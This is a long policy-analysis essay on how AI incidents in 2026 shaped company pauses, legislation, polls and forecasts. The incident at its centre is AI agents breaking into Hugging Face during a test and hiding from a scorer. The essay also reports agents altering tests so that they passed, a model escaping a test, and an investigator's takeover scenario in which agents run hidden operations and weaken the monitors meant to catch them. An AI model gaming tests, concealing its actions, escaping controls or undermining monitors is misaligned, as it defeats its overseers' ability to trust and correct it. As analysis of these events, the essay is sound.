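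Cotra, one of the investigators, went much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She compared the break-in with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, in which a single agent might alter a test so that it passed. She felt that AI systems had come more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full takeover. She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, and the company would meanwhile hand over more and more of its work.

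"More than half of the way" is only an impression, and each step in that sequence could fail. One reader suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to finish their task, and that concealment had helped. That may well be true, but Hugging Face would have been no better off. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet, which is a reasonable question about any test of hacking ability.

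### The letter, the essay and the order of events

The new warnings followed the accident, whereas those in 2023 had followed a popular product. The table lists the main events of the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by unidentified AI agents | A victim, but nobody to blame |
| 21 July | OpenAI says the agents were its own | A famous company and an admission |
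| 28 July | The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appears | A public argument about the speed of development |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | Evidence that the problem was not limited to OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training | A cost that a company accepted |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | The scale of the attack and the agents' reasons |
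| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | A call from the head of a leading laboratory |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce talks on AI | Diplomacy |
| 29 September | Trump and technology executives sign an accord | A voluntary federal response |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | People in power who say they want rules |

OpenAI's admission gave the letter a timely example, but the letter appeared only a week later, so its organisers may have started work before the admission. Several company pauses came before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have caused them.

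Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

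These endorsements made it much harder to treat the break-in by OpenAI's agents as one company's bad management, because competitors were saying that all the companies, including their own, were moving too fast. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) dates the industry-wide discussion of speed to the autumn, not to July. This suggests that the essay and the events around it spread the concern more widely than the break-in had on its own.

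The Future of Life Institute had published an earlier appeal in October 2025. Signed by Hinton, Bengio and thousands of other people, it asked for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The appeal was briefly in the news, and no leading laboratory slowed down. Famous scientists supported it, but it did not follow a recent accident, and few of its signatories ran companies that would have had to stop. There is no way to tell which of these differences from the later one mattered more.

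### What the companies stopped

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the damage and delayed some of its largest training runs. On 18 August it reported a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release. It kept its biggest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

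On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training. The company then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Eight days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

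The 2023 pause letter asked for a six-month pause, but none followed. These pauses did happen, although they were much shorter and no outsider could verify them. The accident was probably the main reason, though OpenAI says it was also tightening its safeguards because of what its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could do. OpenAI still began releasing the model on 3 September, less than two months after the attack.

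In the 2020 exchange about accidents of different sizes, one participant expected small accidents to make companies moderately more cautious, and another expected them to make companies much more cautious. A few weeks of paused training and one cancelled release are closer to the first forecast. If the pause OpenAI announced in September turned out to be long, the second would look more accurate.

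### What Washington did

Trump did not want to slow AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). On 29 September he said he would never "stifle" the technology. The same day, he signed an accord with technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but the accord is voluntary. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

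This took much the same form as the promises that seven companies had made to Biden's White House in July 2023. Three years later, after AI agents had attacked a real company, the federal government again asked for promises. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Trump's Executive Order 14409 includes measures on national security risks but rules out requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

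The administration did take part in two other responses. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, it announced regular talks between the United States and China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, confirmed that it was investigating the leading laboratories. According to press reports, this inquiry had started before OpenAI's admission, so the break-in may not have caused it. An investigation by Senator Josh Hawley in early September was clearly about Hugging Face.

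In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by mid-September, some meant to help the industry grow. The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 23 September 2026). Until the department had staff and rules, nobody could train a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Some offenders could face 20 years in prison.

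A pause was no longer far outside what politicians would discuss. But introducing a bill is easy, and both versions went to committee. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged at the end of September that the only thing Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

The election on 3 November gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues describe a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, that plans to work out the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on them. Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and audits. The bill would also make companies disclose when AI systems help build new ones. Her work on the bill is the clearest sign that the accident was affecting legislation, though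 Representative Jay Obernolte had already introduced a frontier AI bill in June, before the break-in, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). His bill is another example of Kingdon's prepared solution.

The bills that moved fastest were about other issues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Restrictions on selling chips to China gained support after Huang acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that his testimony to Congress that week had made lawmakers feel more urgency about AI in general. No AI system had done anything to cause that urgency, so the episode was not an accident, a demonstration or a warning.

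Lawmakers still disagreed at that point about whether federal rules should override state laws. California and New York had passed laws before the Hugging Face incident, so those laws can't have been responses to it. California's, passed in 2025 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027.

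Europe also had a reporting rule, in the part of the AI Act that ChatGPT had made urgent. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the rule may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had never intended to release. Lawmakers in 2023 were mainly thinking about products that people could use.

### What the polls can show

Pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, but rarely asked the same question before and after July. YouGov (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about trust in February and March. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports survey results from August. Most of the questions about the pace of AI and about human survival came in September. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre, asked about pace, and Quinnipiac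 asked about survival in a second poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | YouGov | Trust AI little or not at all | 58% |
| March | Quinnipiac University Poll | Can trust information from AI hardly ever or only some of the time | 76% |
| June | Pew | More concerned than excited | 52% |
| August | Rutgers | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 46% |
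| September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 73 percent is well above the 55 percent Monmouth found in January 2023 and the 43 percent YouGov found that November. Differences in question wording explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that more Americans now take the idea seriously. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, and attributes this to what AI leaders had been saying.

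He may be right, but the September polls can't separate the effect of the accident from that of the warnings, because both were in the news. Two poll series that go back further show less dramatic changes. Confidence in AI was the same in August as in late 2024, though Republicans had replaced Democrats as the more confident party. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared technology would make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. The break-in is an unlikely cause of that rise, because an agent that hacks a website does not obviously threaten anybody's job.

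Gallup (2026) found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but no higher than the 40 percent in 2023. Unlike Pew's figures, Gallup's fell after 2023 and then rose again, which fits Downs's idea that interest in a problem can revive. The figures are annual, so they don't show what caused the rise.

More people wanted to slow AI development than to pause it. Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report of the Quinnipiac poll, gives 47 percent for slowing the development of powerful AI until its safety can be assessed, 30 percent for pausing it, 14 percent for the current pace and 5 percent for a faster one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference for slowing down over stopping. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent also thought it important to keep competing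 with China, so the emphasis on competition that prevailed after DeepSeek was still popular.

It is less clear that voters cared enough to change their vote. In one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres that day, so many were probably thinking about electricity bills and land. In a Gallup survey just before the election, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

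### Were the accident forecasts wrong or early?

The case that the forecasters were early rather than wrong is much stronger than it was at the end of 2023. The forecaster who gave odds in 2020 put 90 percent on an accident comparable to something the law punishes. The Hugging Face incident fits, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it. He put 60 percent on an AI system doing a great deal of damage and hiding its plan from its own users. The incident partly fits that too, though the damage was limited and the agents were hiding from a scorer. Kokotajlo's respondent had predicted ordinary failures that AI systems would try to cover up, and Kokotajlo came to think that sceptics would most likely change their minds through a series of minor incidents.

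Supporters of this reading can also point to what followed. Companies that had ignored a 2023 call to pause stopped some of their training. The heads of three leading laboratories agreed in public about the pace of development, and a new group in Congress began to prepare for the next incident. All this happened without any deaths, so the threshold of roughly 300 deaths that Soares's colleague at MIRI had set for a warning shot now looks too high, at least for a change in how companies behave.

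The other reading is that the forecasters were wrong about what mattered most to people making plans. They expected an accident to draw the world's attention to AI risk, but by July 2026 the world had been paying attention for more than three years. About half of Americans were already mainly concerned about AI. Reporters knew whom to call, OpenAI was one of the most famous companies in the world, and METR had staff who could investigate. A similar break-in in 2021 might have been a one-day story in the technology press. On this view, the accident drew wide attention only because ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 had prepared people for it.

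Governments' response so far also supports the second reading. An accident that showed AI agents acting against their instructions led to a voluntary accord, some inquiries and several bills, but a rise in electricity prices and a scandal about an executive had more influence on Congress. The president was not persuaded. A forecaster who had predicted in 2020 that an accident would spur the government to act would have had little evidence for it by December 2026.

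The forecasters seem to have been wrong about what would come first and roughly right that accidents would make developers more careful. Their record could still improve if the new Congress, which had not yet met in December, passes a law requiring audits or incident reports. There may not be a clearer case to judge their forecasts by. Cotra called the break-in "a major warning shot" that might be the last, because the agents made little effort to hide from people and later agents could hide. The public learned of most of the 2026 accidents from the companies responsible, and The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to have much deeper access to models, transcripts and training data after future incidents. Without that access, a worse accident could attract less attention than the break-in did.

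## Forecasting the next shock and the response to it

It is better to ask what kind of event will next draw attention to AI risk separately from what people will do about it, because the evidence for the two questions is different. Before ChatGPT, most forecasters combined them by imagining an accident and then arguing about whether anybody would learn from it. The shocks of 2022–2026 give a rough idea of the likely triggers, but they are too few and too recent to show how governments respond over many years, for which older technologies provide a longer record.

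### Warnings from other technologies

AI Impacts describes twelve warning signs from fields such as nuclear power, genetic engineering and medical research, and rates the harm each did. Most are accidents, discoveries of problems that already existed, or demonstrations of a new ability.

| Event | Type | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Accident | Too small to measure | Safety rules that were already getting stricter became stricter still |
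| Chernobyl, 1986 | Accident | Catastrophic locally | Two treaties, and Italy closed its nuclear plants |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Accident | Significant locally | The US Oil Pollution Act |
| Mad cow disease, 1995 | Accident | Significant regionally | European bans on genetically modified organisms |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Accident | Significant locally | Germany decided to give up nuclear power |
| Extreme weather, various dates | Disaster | Up to catastrophic locally | Unclear effect on climate policy |
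| COVID-19 lab-leak hypothesis, 2019 | Possible accident | Significant globally | No significant change |
| Jewish Chronic Disease study, 1964 | Discovery | Low to significant locally | Hearings, and research committees at more hospitals |
| Willowbrook hepatitis study, 1971 | Discovery | Low to significant locally | The US National Research Act |
| Tuskegee syphilis study, 1972 | Discovery | Significant locally | The US National Research Act |
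| Ozone hole, 1985 | Discovery | Significant regionally | The Montreal Protocol |
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Demonstration | None | European bans on genetically modified organisms |

The medical cases are further evidence that the amount of harm is a poor predictor of the response. Congress passed a law on medical research within two years of the news that the Tuskegee study had harmed hundreds of men, but policy on risky virus research hardly changed after COVID-19.

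At Three Mile Island, a reactor partly melted down and released some radioactive gas. The harm was too small to measure, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident, had opened 12 days earlier. The accident led to no treaty, but the American nuclear industry then founded an institute to inspect its plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, a worse accident, plant operators around the world copied that model.

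The ozone hole could be detected only with instruments. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. Measurements published in 1985 showed a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to phase the gases out. By then a United Nations agency had done preparatory work for an agreement, and the manufacturer DuPont had substitutes to sell. AI Impacts also credits the hole with the Vienna Convention on ozone, but governments adopted that two months before the measurements appeared. The closest equivalent for AI would be a warning from experts, supported by a new measurement.

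Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, hurt nobody, and cloning has little to do with modifying crops. Still, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and supermarkets stopped selling them. AI Impacts also lists this result for mad cow disease, so it is impossible to say how much was due to Dolly.

Sputnik is the best-known harmless demonstration, though it is not among the twelve. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced plans to launch satellites two years before the Soviet launch of October 1957, so specialists had little reason to be surprised, but the public was shocked. Congress created NASA in 1958, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Americans responded by trying to go faster,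 as South Korea and China did after AlphaGo.

AI Impacts lists only events that activists managed to use, so its list can't show how often such events fail.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, helps to fill this gap. It describes AI incidents that happened in the nine months before the Hugging Face disclosure and drew little lasting response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. The story reached front pages, but Congress held only one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing, and people had largely forgotten the story by the new year. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document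 that Mythos Preview had escaped from a test and posted on public web pages. On 1 July, a security firm described what seemed to be the first extortion group to run its attacks entirely with AI.

By contrast, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the leaders of a House subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The essay attributes this response to a good story and to a famous laboratory telling people that it mattered. But Anthropic also told people that the Chinese hacking campaign mattered, and they still lost interest.

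These examples have the opposite bias to AI Impacts' list, because the essay deliberately picked incidents that people had ignored. Estimating the failure rate fairly would require a log of all serious incidents, kept by someone who did not yet know which would become famous.

### When a crisis leads to an international agreement

Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggest that an international agreement is more likely after a crisis if a trusted institution can already bring governments together, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are compatible, and somebody has a workable solution ready.

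Chernobyl met all five fairly well. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, so the Soviet Union could not keep the accident secret. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had engineers and people who could draft a treaty. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning each other about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. Fukushima received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but countries argued about where it came from. Their pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, cannot be directly enforced and does not include the United States.

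AI in 2023 met none of the conditions completely.

| Condition | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A trusted institution | No international body had both technical expertise in AI and the standing to broker a treaty |
| A clear cause | Everyone knew which products had caused the alarm, but experts disagreed about the danger |
| Harm across borders | The products had spread around the world, but the catastrophe people feared had not happened |
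| Compatible interests | Governments worried about similar risks but competed for the same industry |
| A ready solution | People had proposed testing and licences, but there was no agreed way to check on other countries |

Someone using these conditions in early 2023 would have predicted a weak agreement at best, and the Bletchley declaration was non-binding. This is weak evidence for the conditions, because most crises don't produce a treaty. The conditions also overlap and come from a handful of cases. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but its work on the treaty began before ChatGPT, and the text is mainly about human rights and democracy.

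The conditions don't help predict domestic law, which needs only one government to act. Anyone relying on them may also undervalue modest first steps. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union began with a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, and broader agreements came years later. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could be a similar start, or the two governments may hardly use it.

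### Whether to wait for a warning

Many people who worry about AI have told each other that the world will take the risk seriously after a bad enough accident. Several writers have argued against this idea since 2025, for different reasons.

Holly Elmore left another field to found PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that a disaster persuades only people who already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, the public has lost interest, and some people refuse to believe it. Elmore thinks a warning works when it quickly confirms that something a person already considered a sign of danger has happened, and suggests what to do next.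 ChatGPT was such a warning for her because she had long wondered whether a machine could ever talk like a person.

Her argument gets some support from a study in which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked sceptics what would change their minds. The sceptics expected that AI incidents killing 100,000 people or doing over $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.10 percent to only 0.25 percent. They expected to raise it to 1 percent if an evaluation found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. However, people are not always good at predicting their own reactions.

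The best reply to Elmore is that surprise matters too, and preparation reduces it. One writer on AI risk admitted he had barely reacted to the Hugging Face attack because it was so easy to predict, but state attorneys general who had shown no particular interest in AI takeover called the attack "unprecedented and alarming".

The press reaction to Hugging Face is mixed evidence. The day after OpenAI's admission, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, were already asking whether it would lead to safety regulation, so at least some reporters knew how to interpret it. But a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. (The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

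Bing's chatbot is a better example for Elmore's side. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern treats the reaction to its threats as a missed warning. He has also objected to people who laughed at the threats as they would at a small child's. People can laugh at a child, he argued, because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent adults, and nobody knows this about an AI system.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects to political plans that depend on a shock and gives several ways they could fail. The shock may never come, because safeguards might stop all small-scale misuse and leave only attackers capable of something enormous. Jobs may disappear too slowly for any one month to make news. People may also miss AI's role in a shock, since a cyberattack that used AI looks much like any other, and finding the source of a disease can take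 years. Or the shock may draw attention to the wrong problem. If a fake video causes a stock market panic, politicians will probably regulate fake videos, and if unemployment rises, they will call the unions rather than people who study AI safety.

Leicht's most pessimistic point is that there may be only one chance, because the first shock forces politicians to take sides and draft laws, and later shocks have less effect. The record does not support a strong version of this. Politicians had taken sides on AI by 2025, but the Hugging Face break-in still helped to create a new group in Congress and led companies to pause training, which they had refused to do in 2023. Leicht's point that a shock can draw attention to the wrong problem is better supported. DeepSeek made officials think about China, and lawmakers' sudden interest in late 2026 was largely about chip exports.

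*How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* replies to this kind of caution by arguing that slow coalition-building will probably not be enough against companies that make token gestures towards safety, and that campaigners should prepare for a sudden change in what the public will accept. It considers a disaster the most likely cause of such a change, and mass unemployment the next most likely. Leicht also wants preparation, including alliances with unions and people who can quickly establish whether AI caused some harm. He mainly objects to counting on a shock or trying to create one. In 2026 Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quoted his warning that "salience-fishing" makes politics more volatile, which could hurt the people doing it.

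Others made a fuller case for preparation in 2026, before the break-in. They argued that a warning had become more likely than older theories suggested. Companies replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might act early and clumsily instead of waiting. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so they may misjudge what they can get away with. The resulting incident would probably be ambiguous, and people might respond well or badly. They therefore saw value in deciding beforehand what evidence would justify which response, while nobody is panicking or defending a product.

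People who have prepared for a warning may want to see one and exaggerate weak evidence, and the public may then stop listening. Supporters of preparation acknowledge this danger and say that nobody should manufacture a warning.

The events of July 2026 show how preparation can help and how it can go wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes two proposals that members of Congress put forward after the attack: the FRONTIER Act, a new version of a June draft, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems.

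Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and one of the models had never been released, so the bill probably would not have applied to the attack that gave its sponsors an opportunity to advance it. They could still amend it, but a solution prepared in advance may suit the event it was designed for better than the one that occurs.

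Later in 2026, people who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development published a more pessimistic analysis of whether a warning could bring one about. The warning would have to happen, come early enough, affect people strongly, be sudden and surprising, look like AI's fault, and turn people against more AI development. A policy would also have to be ready. They thought an AI-made pandemic would probably not be blamed on AI, because nobody could prove AI's role, and would probably not turn people against AI, because they would want it to find a cure. They expected military uses mostly to make governments want more of the technology.

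Their comparison of earlier cyberattacks helps forecast what will draw attention. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside computer security remembers it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. The American attack was less technically sophisticated but interrupted more people's routines.

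If seven conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance, all seven would hold only about a fifth of the time. That would make the pessimism look reasonable, but these conditions are not independent, and some may not be necessary. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face disrupted almost nobody's routine, yet the leading laboratories paused some of their work. The pessimists were also judging whether a warning would stop superintelligence, a much higher standard than whether it would produce a useful law. They accept that good regulation might come through many small steps.

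Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both doubted the value of warnings before ChatGPT, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The main worry in *Will there be warning shots?*, from the book's online supplement, is that people will misread the warning. It argues that a superintelligent system would not act clumsily enough for people to stop it, so any disaster that humanity survives will probably come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used a weaker system to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people, and that they needed to build better AI quickly for defence.

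The supplement also compares AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials, because they understood the spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, the company usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

Later events have partly contradicted this view. The supplement, written in August 2025, predicted that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, but in July 2026 it was very big news. OpenAI also traced some of the agents' cheating to rewards in their training. This went further than a patch, though OpenAI still understood much less about the cheating than NASA's engineers did about the Apollo 1 fire. Several heads of AI companies said the problem was the pace of their own work, not just bad people.

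The supplement does not claim that misreading is certain. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI accident in the same way. All these writers, including Leicht, agree that the response to an event depends heavily on what people were already ready to do.

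### A worked forecast

A simple calculation can show how these disagreements affect a forecast. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants the probability that the next salience shock leads to a US federal safety law within a year:

P(response) = Σ P(type) × P(attention | type) × P(concern | attention) × P(policy | concern)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the product for each type of trigger (accident, demonstration and testimony).

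The first input is six shocks since late 2022. Three were demonstrations (ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and Mythos Preview), two were testimony (the warnings of 2023 and of autumn 2026), and one was an accident (the Hugging Face break-in). With so few cases, raw shares are unreliable, and a type that had not yet happened would get a probability of zero. A standard correction is to add one imaginary case of each of the three types. If *k* of *n* shocks were of a given type, the probability that the next shock is of that type is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 3).

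The other numbers are illustrative. They are there to show how the calculation works, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Type | Cases | P(type) | P(attention given type), illustrative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Testimony | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Accident | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.50 before rounding. "Attention" needs a stricter meaning here than in the definition of a shock, because all six events had already drawn somebody's attention and the formula would otherwise count it twice. A reasonable threshold is at least 60 percent of American adults telling a pollster they have followed the news. Mythos Preview would probably have missed it, since the general public hardly reacted. The autumn warnings met it, as 69 percent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll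 that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

Public concern could count as having risen if the share of Americans who tell Pew they are mainly concerned about AI is at least five points higher in its next survey. That happened in 2023 but not after DeepSeek. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August 2026 to 39 percent in September, which could be chance. An illustrative probability for a five-point rise in the Pew survey is 0.4.

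Policy means that the president signs a law placing binding safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. No such law followed the rise in concern in 2023. Demand for one had grown by late 2026, and a Quinnipiac University poll found 86 percent support for independent safety standards. But Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain, and Donald Trump could veto it. An illustrative probability is 0.2.

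The answer is 0.50 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Range tried | P(response) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of trigger | Certainly a demonstration, or certainly an accident | 3.2% to 5.6% |
| Attention | Each value 0.2 lower or higher | 2.4% to 5.6% |
| Concern | 0.2 to 0.6 | 2% to 6% |
| Policy | 0.05 to 0.6 | 1% to 12% |

The chance of policy given concern changes the answer most, partly because it has the widest range. Doubling the value for concern would have the same effect as doubling the value for policy. The wide range is justified because a forecaster who thinks the president will block everything could defend 5 percent, while one who expects the new Congress to attach a popular measure to a bill he has to sign could defend 60 percent.

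The type of trigger seems to matter little, but this result depends on the formula's assumption that the trigger doesn't affect the probability of concern or policy. Suppose instead that the probabilities of concern and policy were 0.6 and 0.3 after an accident, but 0.3 and 0.1 after a demonstration. An accident would then be about ten times as likely as a demonstration to lead to a law (12.6 percent versus 1.2 percent). Six shocks are too few to tell which assumption is right. The largest rise in concern came when a demonstration and expert warnings had both been in the news, while the clearest pauses by companies followed an accident.

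The formula also omits events that fit none of the three types, such as Jensen Huang's affair, which made lawmakers feel more urgency about AI. If it counts as a seventh shock, with "other" as a fourth type, the correction becomes (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 4). Demonstrations then get 36 percent, testimony 27 percent, and accidents and other events 18 percent each. "Other" would also include a jump in unemployment or electricity prices.

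Officials can also act without the public, as they did after Mythos Preview, and Congress might pass a law even if no new shock occurs. A forecaster should also estimate the chance of a law without a shock, to avoid crediting the shock with a bill that would have passed anyway. State laws need a separate forecast. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, and the Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026.

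### How to write the forecast down

A forecast needs a date and a threshold that other people can check. "Congress will respond to the next accident" is too vague, because a response could be a hearing, a speech or a law. A better question is whether the House Homeland Security Committee will approve the AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in that committee, four months after its introduction, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session. A second question could be whether the final text covers unreleased models during testing, since a law that leaves them out might pass without addressing the problem.

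Deciding what counts as a response can change the forecast more than any dispute about AI. If a voluntary accord counts as policy, the last input in the worked example might rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which would raise the forecast from 4 to 16 percent. The forecaster should settle this before the event, because afterwards it is tempting to count whatever happened.

The forecast should also cover how people will describe the event. The same break-in might be described as a failure of computer security, a careless company's mistake, Chinese competition or a case of AI systems disobeying people, and each description suggests a different law. A forecaster can give each description a probability and later check which is most common in the first hundred news reports. The forecaster should check again after a month, because people took several weeks to see the Hugging Face attack as more than a security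 fault. A narrow description can also let politicians stop early. Transformer observed that if Congress passed a bill on chatbots, politicians could say they had acted and leave aside harder problems such as cybersecurity and job losses.

A forecast of responses should also include a probability for acceleration. A shock can speed up AI development without causing concern, since the investors who rushed into AI after ChatGPT were not worried about it. If a widely noticed shock had a 60 percent chance of causing a measurable rise in AI investment (again an illustrative number), the probability of both would be 0.50 × 0.6, or 30 percent, more than seven times the probability of a safety law.

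Voters may support both acceleration and caution. In September 2026 CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose that month, 73 percent preferred safe and responsible development and 23 percent preferred staying ahead of other countries. Politicians rarely have to choose. In 2023, for example, Britain founded a safety institute and also promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. The probabilities of a safety measure and of acceleration can therefore add up to more than 100 percent.
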